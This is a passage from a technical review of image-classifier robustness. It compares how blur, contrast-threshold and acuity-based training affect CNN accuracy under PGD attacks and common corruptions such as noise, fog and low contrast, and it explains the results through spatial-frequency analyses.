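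The attack may also have been too weak. An ordinary network normally fails almost completely under PGD at ε = 2/255. When Grabinski and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with half that ε, its accuracy fell to 7.2%, far below the 43% that Raj and colleagues' figures imply. Raj and colleagues call their attack standard but don't give the number of steps. It may have taken too few, or ε may refer to colour values after normalisation, which would make the perturbation only about half a grey level. A proper attack at ε = 2/255 would probably succeed far more often against both networks, and the four-point difference between them might disappear.

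### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Researchers insist on such attacks because a defence can block one method of finding the network's errors without removing them. Accuracy under the blocked method is then high, but another method still finds the errors.

Suppose an engineer applied DVD's newborn contrast threshold to every test image, which Lu and colleagues do not do. A typical attacker, unaware of the filter, would compute a perturbation for the network alone. Much of it would consist of new gratings with a contrast of perhaps 0.2%. The filter would remove these because they are below its 2% threshold, and the defence would look successful. An attacker who knew about the filter would instead alter gratings that are already strong enough to pass. Raising one from 3.0% to 3.2% would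 change the image by the same amount, and the filter would not remove the change.

The random noise inside VOneNets and EVNets can create a similar problem. Croce and colleagues exclude most such defences from their benchmark by accepting only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. In their view, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

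DVD and VAC meet all three conditions because they change only the training images and produce an ordinary network. PGD therefore attacks the whole model, with no hidden filter to miss, which makes the DVD results more credible than those of many earlier defences. PGD was also slightly more damaging than the single-step FGSM, as expected. If one large step had done more damage than many small ones, that would have been a sign that PGD's search was failing.

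An attacker can still try different searches on an ordinary network, so testing with one attack is not enough. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and accepts adaptive attacks that find further errors. In Croce and colleagues' tutorial, simple PGD left an adversarially trained network with 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8/255. An improved PGD lowered this to 54%, and a further search with a different loss function lowered it to 52%. The six-point difference is only three pictures, but it is larger than the difference between VAC and ordinary training.

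Increasing ε would be another easy check on both methods. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and a higher measured accuracy would mean the attack is broken. Plotting accuracy for ε from 0.001 to 4/255 and beyond would show where DVD's advantage ends. The code for both DVD and VAC is public.

### The band of frequencies a network uses

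An attacker who follows the gradient will put the perturbation wherever the network is sensitive, including at low frequencies. Limits on acuity may therefore give little protection, even though adversarial perturbations often contain mostly high frequencies and a network that ignored those frequencies would be immune to that part of the perturbation. Shao and colleagues found that training on low frequencies gave little or no protection, which is consistent with this argument.

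In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks depend on. They converted ImageNet pictures to grey, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each band, they found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% on a 16-category task. Noise does the most damage in the bands that a viewer needs, so these thresholds show the viewer's "channel", the range of frequencies it uses for recognition.

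The channel of 14 human participants was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was about twice its lowest. The channels of 76 networks were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. At many frequencies, noise that hardly affected people therefore made the networks fail. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%.

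Subramanian and colleagues found the opposite relation for adversarial robustness when they compared ten versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Stronger training made the networks more accurate under a PGD attack but also widened their channels, making them less like people. The three properties of the channel accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, though three unrelated properties would account for about a third of the variation among ten networks by chance. The separate relations with width and peak sensitivity were still statistically significant.

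Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Their results give little support to this for adversarial attacks, since the most robust networks had wide channels. They also note that they have not shown that the channel causes the differences in robustness.

The widening may partly come from the test. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, and the fog example suggests that low contrast is especially hard for them. If such a network's accuracy is only slightly above 50% before any noise is added, a little noise in almost any band will push it below the threshold, and its channel will look wide. The widest estimate, 5.98 octaves, also covers nearly the whole range of bands tested, so its exact value means little.

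The same measurement would be useful for networks trained with DVD or VAC. If their channels were narrower than those of ordinary networks, attacking these networks at 4/255 could test Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion without the effects of adversarial training.

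## Which corruptions each restriction helps, and why

In several experiments, training with blur made networks better at handling pixel noise, but it barely improved their handling of fog, low contrast or altered brightness and sometimes worsened it. According to the most developed explanation, each corruption affects some spatial frequencies more than others, and a network loses more accuracy when it relies heavily on the affected frequencies.

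### Adding one grating at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped the sensitivity of networks by adding a single grating to each test image. If U is a grating of one frequency and orientation, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, the altered image is

x + r · v · U.

Here v sets the strength of the grating, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Yin and colleagues measured the error rate over many images at each frequency and orientation. They plotted the results as a grid, called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

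With v = 4 for CIFAR-10 and v = 15.7 for ImageNet, the stripes change a typical colour value by about 32 and 18 grey levels respectively. Both the stripes and the object behind them are easy to see.

Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial perturbations. When they added patterns of different frequencies to the test images, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. When the added pattern was random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of them.

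A heat map shows which added patterns disturb a network, but not exactly which frequencies it depends on. Other researchers have removed individual frequencies and measured the loss of accuracy, according to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023). Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when low-pass filtering had reduced the images to blobs of colour, and reached 50% with high-pass detail that people can barely see. A network can therefore learn to recognise an object's category from either end of the spectrum.

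In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022), Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that a CNN's sensitivity to each frequency follows from how much of that frequency its training images contain. If so, blurring those images should shift the sensitivity towards low frequencies.

### Where the corruptions lie in the spectrum

To find out which frequencies a corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version and averaged the spectra of the differences. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images are weak at high frequencies, so the noise obscures high-frequency detail most. Blur also mainly affects high frequencies. For fog and reduced contrast, most of the difference lies at low frequencies.

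Reducing contrast to 30% lowers the amplitude of every grating, coarse or fine, by 70%, so contrast fits this scheme less neatly than it seems to. The difference between the original and reduced images is mostly low-frequency only because the original is.

Yin and colleagues then trained and tested networks with a fixed filter applied to the input images. For ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept patterns of up to 22 cycles across the image. The table shows the accuracy of five ResNet-50 networks, averaged over the five severities of each corruption.

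| Test images | Ordinary | Trained with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| Brightness | 69.8% | 66.9% | 62.1% | 69.2% | 74.1% |
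| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |

The low-pass filter improved accuracy on noise and defocus blur, but lowered it by about 10 points on low contrast and 17 on fog, compared with 5 on clean images. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect on all four corruptions. Since the filter was the deliberate difference between these networks, this is experimental evidence that the available frequencies affect which corruptions a network can handle. The low-pass filter lowered accuracy on brightness only slightly more than on clean images, so most of that loss may reflect lower accuracy in general.

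When Zhang and colleagues trained a network at low resolution first, it had the same strengths and weaknesses as the one with the high-pass filter. This supports their inference that the network had come to depend more on high frequencies.

### The same filter applied to noise and to low contrast

A small calculation shows why blur can counter pixel noise but not reduced contrast. Suppose a network needs to detect a coarse grating with five cycles across a 224-pixel image and an amplitude of 20 grey levels. One copy of the image has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels added to every pixel, and another has its contrast reduced to 30%. A Gaussian blur of σ = 2 then smooths the original and both copies.

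The blur keeps 96% of the grating. It cancels most of the noise because it averages neighbouring pixels, where the noise is as often positive as negative. The noise's standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 2σ√π, or about 7.

| Image | Grating, before → after blur | Noise, before → after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 → 19.2 | none |
| Noisy | 20 → 19.2 | 20 → 2.8 |
| Low contrast | 6 → 5.8 | none |

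In the noisy image, the grating was as strong as the noise before the blur and is about seven times as strong as the noise afterwards. In the low-contrast image, the grating still has only 30% of the strength it has in the clean image after the blur. The blur also doesn't remove a change in brightness, because the average of pixels that are all 30 levels too bright is also 30 levels too bright.

This explains why blur fails to help with low contrast, but not why it makes performance worse. Blur may do harm because it also removes fine detail that the network could use to recognise a faint object. That detail may be especially useful in fog, which adds a pale, slowly varying layer that mostly obscures coarse patterns. The gains from the high-pass filter are consistent with this idea, but Yin and colleagues did not test it directly.

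A network trained on blurred images receives test images unfiltered, with any noise still in them. It can reduce that noise if it learned filters during training that average over larger areas.

### Do robust networks rely on low frequencies?

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) proposes that encouraging brain-like representations during training makes networks more robust partly because they pick up a preference for low frequencies from the brain data. Its frequency analyses support this. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that, in tests with small gratings, the preferred frequencies of robust networks were closer to those of V1 neurons than those of other networks were.

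These findings show that robustness and low-frequency preference occur together, but the preference could be a side effect. Shao and colleagues (2026) examined this for adversarial robustness. They compared seven networks guided with recordings from different human visual areas, along with four controls. They estimated which frequencies each network relied on from the spectrum of the perturbations that fooled it.

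| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation of reliance with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Robustness had its strongest positive correlation with reliance on a middle band of frequencies, while greater reliance on a lower band, 7 to 14 cycles, went with less robustness. When Shao and colleagues trained networks directly to use the middle band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training on low frequencies changed the networks' frequency use much more than brain guidance had, but made them only modestly more robust. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency use is probably a by-product of more human-like representations. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also describes a network that relied on low frequencies and had no resistance to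 PGD attacks.

These results limit the frequency explanation more for attacks than for common corruptions, because an attacker can adapt to the network. The spectrum of pixel noise doesn't depend on which frequencies the network uses.

Middle frequencies may also matter for common corruptions. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that biologically inspired networks used both low and middle frequencies and coped very well with fog and low contrast. Adversarially trained networks, which rely more on low frequencies, did extremely poorly on both. But the VOneNet and EVNet, which are also biologically inspired, did worse than an ordinary network on weather effects. Using middle frequencies is evidently not enough if something else in the network, such as internal noise, hides faint patterns.

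A filter's effect also depends on whether the network was trained with it. When Wolff and colleagues blurred OpenCLIP's test images without retraining the network, its average accuracy over 17 sets of altered images fell from 78% to 72%. Accuracy on noisy images could still have risen, but low-pass filtering alone does not make a network more accurate on damaged images in general.

### When the spectrum gives the wrong prediction

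Training on noise with the same frequency spectrum as a corruption does not necessarily help a network handle that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of simulated fog. The network became more robust to added low-frequency gratings but worse at recognising objects in fog. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest.

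Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies and still classify most images, whereas ignoring low frequencies would mean ignoring most of the picture. Also, an average spectrum gives the strength of the gratings but not how they line up with one another or with the object, so noise with the same spectrum as fog need not look like fog or have the same effect.

The trade-off between noise and fog can also be avoided. AutoAugment, the learned mixture of image alterations, improved accuracy on every corruption in the ImageNet table above. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations, so the gains on those two corruptions did not come from training on them. A network can therefore become more robust to both high- and low-frequency corruptions, but restricting it to one end of the frequency spectrum is a poor way to achieve this.

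Results for JPEG compression are mixed. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on compressed CIFAR-10 images from 80.1% to 84.1%, but lowered it by more than nine points on ImageNet. Jang and Tong, however, found that strong blur in training helped with JPEG compression on ImageNet. The results may differ because their networks, unlike the filtered network, could still use fine detail at test time.

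### Why blur helped with noise in some experiments and not in others

If the frequency explanation is right, the effect of blur on robustness to noise should depend on which frequencies the network uses by the end of training. Blurred images shown only at the beginning should therefore matter less. The results mostly follow this pattern.

| Training | Blurred images in the last stage | Effect on noise |
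|---|---|---|
| Strong mixture (Jang and Tong) | 80% | large gain |
| Visual Acuity Curriculum (Raj and colleagues) | 20% | gain |
| Acuity limit alone (Lu and colleagues) | occasional, as in the baseline | hardly any change |
| Low resolution first (Zhang and colleagues) | none | loss |

The rows come from different networks and datasets, so their order is only suggestive. Avberšek and colleagues found something similar within one experiment, though with filtered images instead of noise. On the most strongly low-pass-filtered images, their coarse-to-fine network did no better than one that had never seen such images, while the network trained on a constant mixture beat people by about 10%.

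The main exception is the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on blur, which failed on noise it had not seen. But their images with uniform noise also had reduced contrast. According to Yin and colleagues, a preference for low frequencies helps with noise but hurts with low contrast, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Testing the same network on uniform noise at full contrast would show whether they did.

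Jang and Tong measured the first step of this explanation by showing gratings to their networks and recording which frequency produced the strongest response in each unit. Networks trained on sharp images responded most strongly to the highest frequencies, those trained with weak blur to intermediate frequencies, and those trained with strong blur to the lowest. In most networks, blur training also made units respond to a wider range of frequencies, especially in the middle layers.

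The second step, that lower preferred frequencies improve performance on noise, is still a conjecture for these networks. Jang and Tong believe that the shift is one key factor and that the wider range may be another, but they did not separate their effects. Yin and colleagues' filter experiment makes the first factor plausible, because a low-pass filter alone improved performance on noise. However, the filter gained only four points on Gaussian noise, while training on noisy images gained 25.

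Raj and colleagues attribute their loss of accuracy on brightness and contrast corruptions to the removal of sparse details, but this explanation is also untested. It would fit the idea that networks fall back on fine detail when the coarse pattern is faint. Neither Raj and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured which frequencies their networks came to prefer.

### Why a contrast threshold might help with noise

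The contrast limit in DVD improved accuracy on noise, but the acuity limit hardly did. One explanation consistent with the frequency account is that the contrast threshold also removes fine detail, and does so for many more epochs than the blur.

Two results support this. The DVD variant with contrast sensitivity function (CSF) multiplication and pooling was similarly robust, although it did not spare strong gratings. Wolff and colleagues found that the human CSF for images shown for 200 milliseconds has nearly the shape of a Gaussian blur with σ of about 2.5 pixels, so filtering an image by contrast sensitivity can amount to little more than blurring it.

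Another explanation concerns the strength of the gratings instead of their frequency. Noise spreads its energy over every frequency in the image, so each component is very faint. For noise with standard deviation s in an image with N pixels and mean brightness m, the power of a typical component relative to that of the mean is

s² / (N · m²).

With s = 20, m = 128 and N = 224 × 224, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, equivalent to a grating with 0.14% contrast. DVD-B's threshold is probably still about 0.4% at age 12. For much of training, then, the network's inputs contain no gratings as faint as those that make up plainly visible noise, and it may never learn to rely on them.

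One weakness of this second explanation is that the threshold acts on gratings that span the whole image, while a CNN's first filters cover only a few pixels. Within that small area, all the noise components add up, and the filter cannot separate one faint grating from another. Lu and colleagues instead credit the strong low-frequency patterns that the limit preserves, but they did not test whether these account for the gain on noise.

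Heat maps could help distinguish these explanations. If the frequency account is right, a contrast-limited network should resist high-frequency gratings and be more easily disturbed by low-frequency ones. If faintness matters instead, the network should resist weak gratings at all frequencies and lose this advantage as v increases. Testing on fog and low contrast would also help, because under the frequency account the network should do poorly on both.

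### The restrictions compared

The next table groups the results by type of corruption. "Mixed" includes cases where accuracy hardly changed, and "unclear" means the researchers tested the corruption but did not single out a gain or a loss.

| Restriction | Noise | Blur | Weather | Compression | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur first, then sharp | mixed: little change (Lu and colleagues), harmed (Zhang and colleagues) | mixed: helped (Lu and colleagues), harmed (Zhang and colleagues) | mixed: little change (Lu and colleagues), slight gains on fog and frost (Zhang and colleagues) | helped (Lu and colleagues) | contrast helped (Zhang and colleagues) |
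| Blur mixed in | mixed: helped (Jang and Tong), little or no gain (Geirhos and colleagues) | helped (Jang and Tong; Yoshihara and colleagues) | mixed: no gain from strong blur (Jang and Tong) | helped (Jang and Tong) | mixed: no gain from strong blur (Jang and Tong) |
| Blur with replay | helped (Raj and colleagues) | helped (Raj and colleagues) | snow and frost helped (Raj and colleagues) | unclear (Raj and colleagues) | harmed (Raj and colleagues) |
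| Contrast threshold | helped (Lu and colleagues) | helped (Lu and colleagues) | helped (Lu and colleagues) | helped (Lu and colleagues) | untested |
| Colour reduction | mixed: little change (Lu and colleagues) | helped, mainly motion and defocus (Lu and colleagues) | mixed: little change (Lu and colleagues) | helped (Lu and colleagues) | untested separately |
| Fixed front end or pooling | helped (Yin and colleagues; Piper and colleagues) | helped (Yin and colleagues; Piper and colleagues) | mixed: fog harmed (Yin and colleagues), weather harmed or helped depending on the version (Piper and colleagues) | mixed: helped on CIFAR-10, harmed on ImageNet (Yin and colleagues) | harmed (Yin and colleagues) |

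The evidence for the contrast threshold is weaker than its row suggests. It comes from one training run, in which the limit helped with most types of corruption, while the result for mixed blur comes from eight architectures. Lu and colleagues also did not test fog, the corruption for which a preference for low frequencies is most harmful, so the threshold's success with "weather" does not contradict the failures in the rows for blur and fixed filters.

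Results on snow differed between datasets. Raj and colleagues found a gain on CIFAR-10, where Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter also gave a small gain, from 85.1% to 86.9%. Jang and Tong found no gain from strong blur on ImageNet. Simulated flakes may occupy different frequencies, relative to the objects, in CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images than in ImageNet's 224-pixel-wide ones, but none of these researchers compared the two sizes directly.
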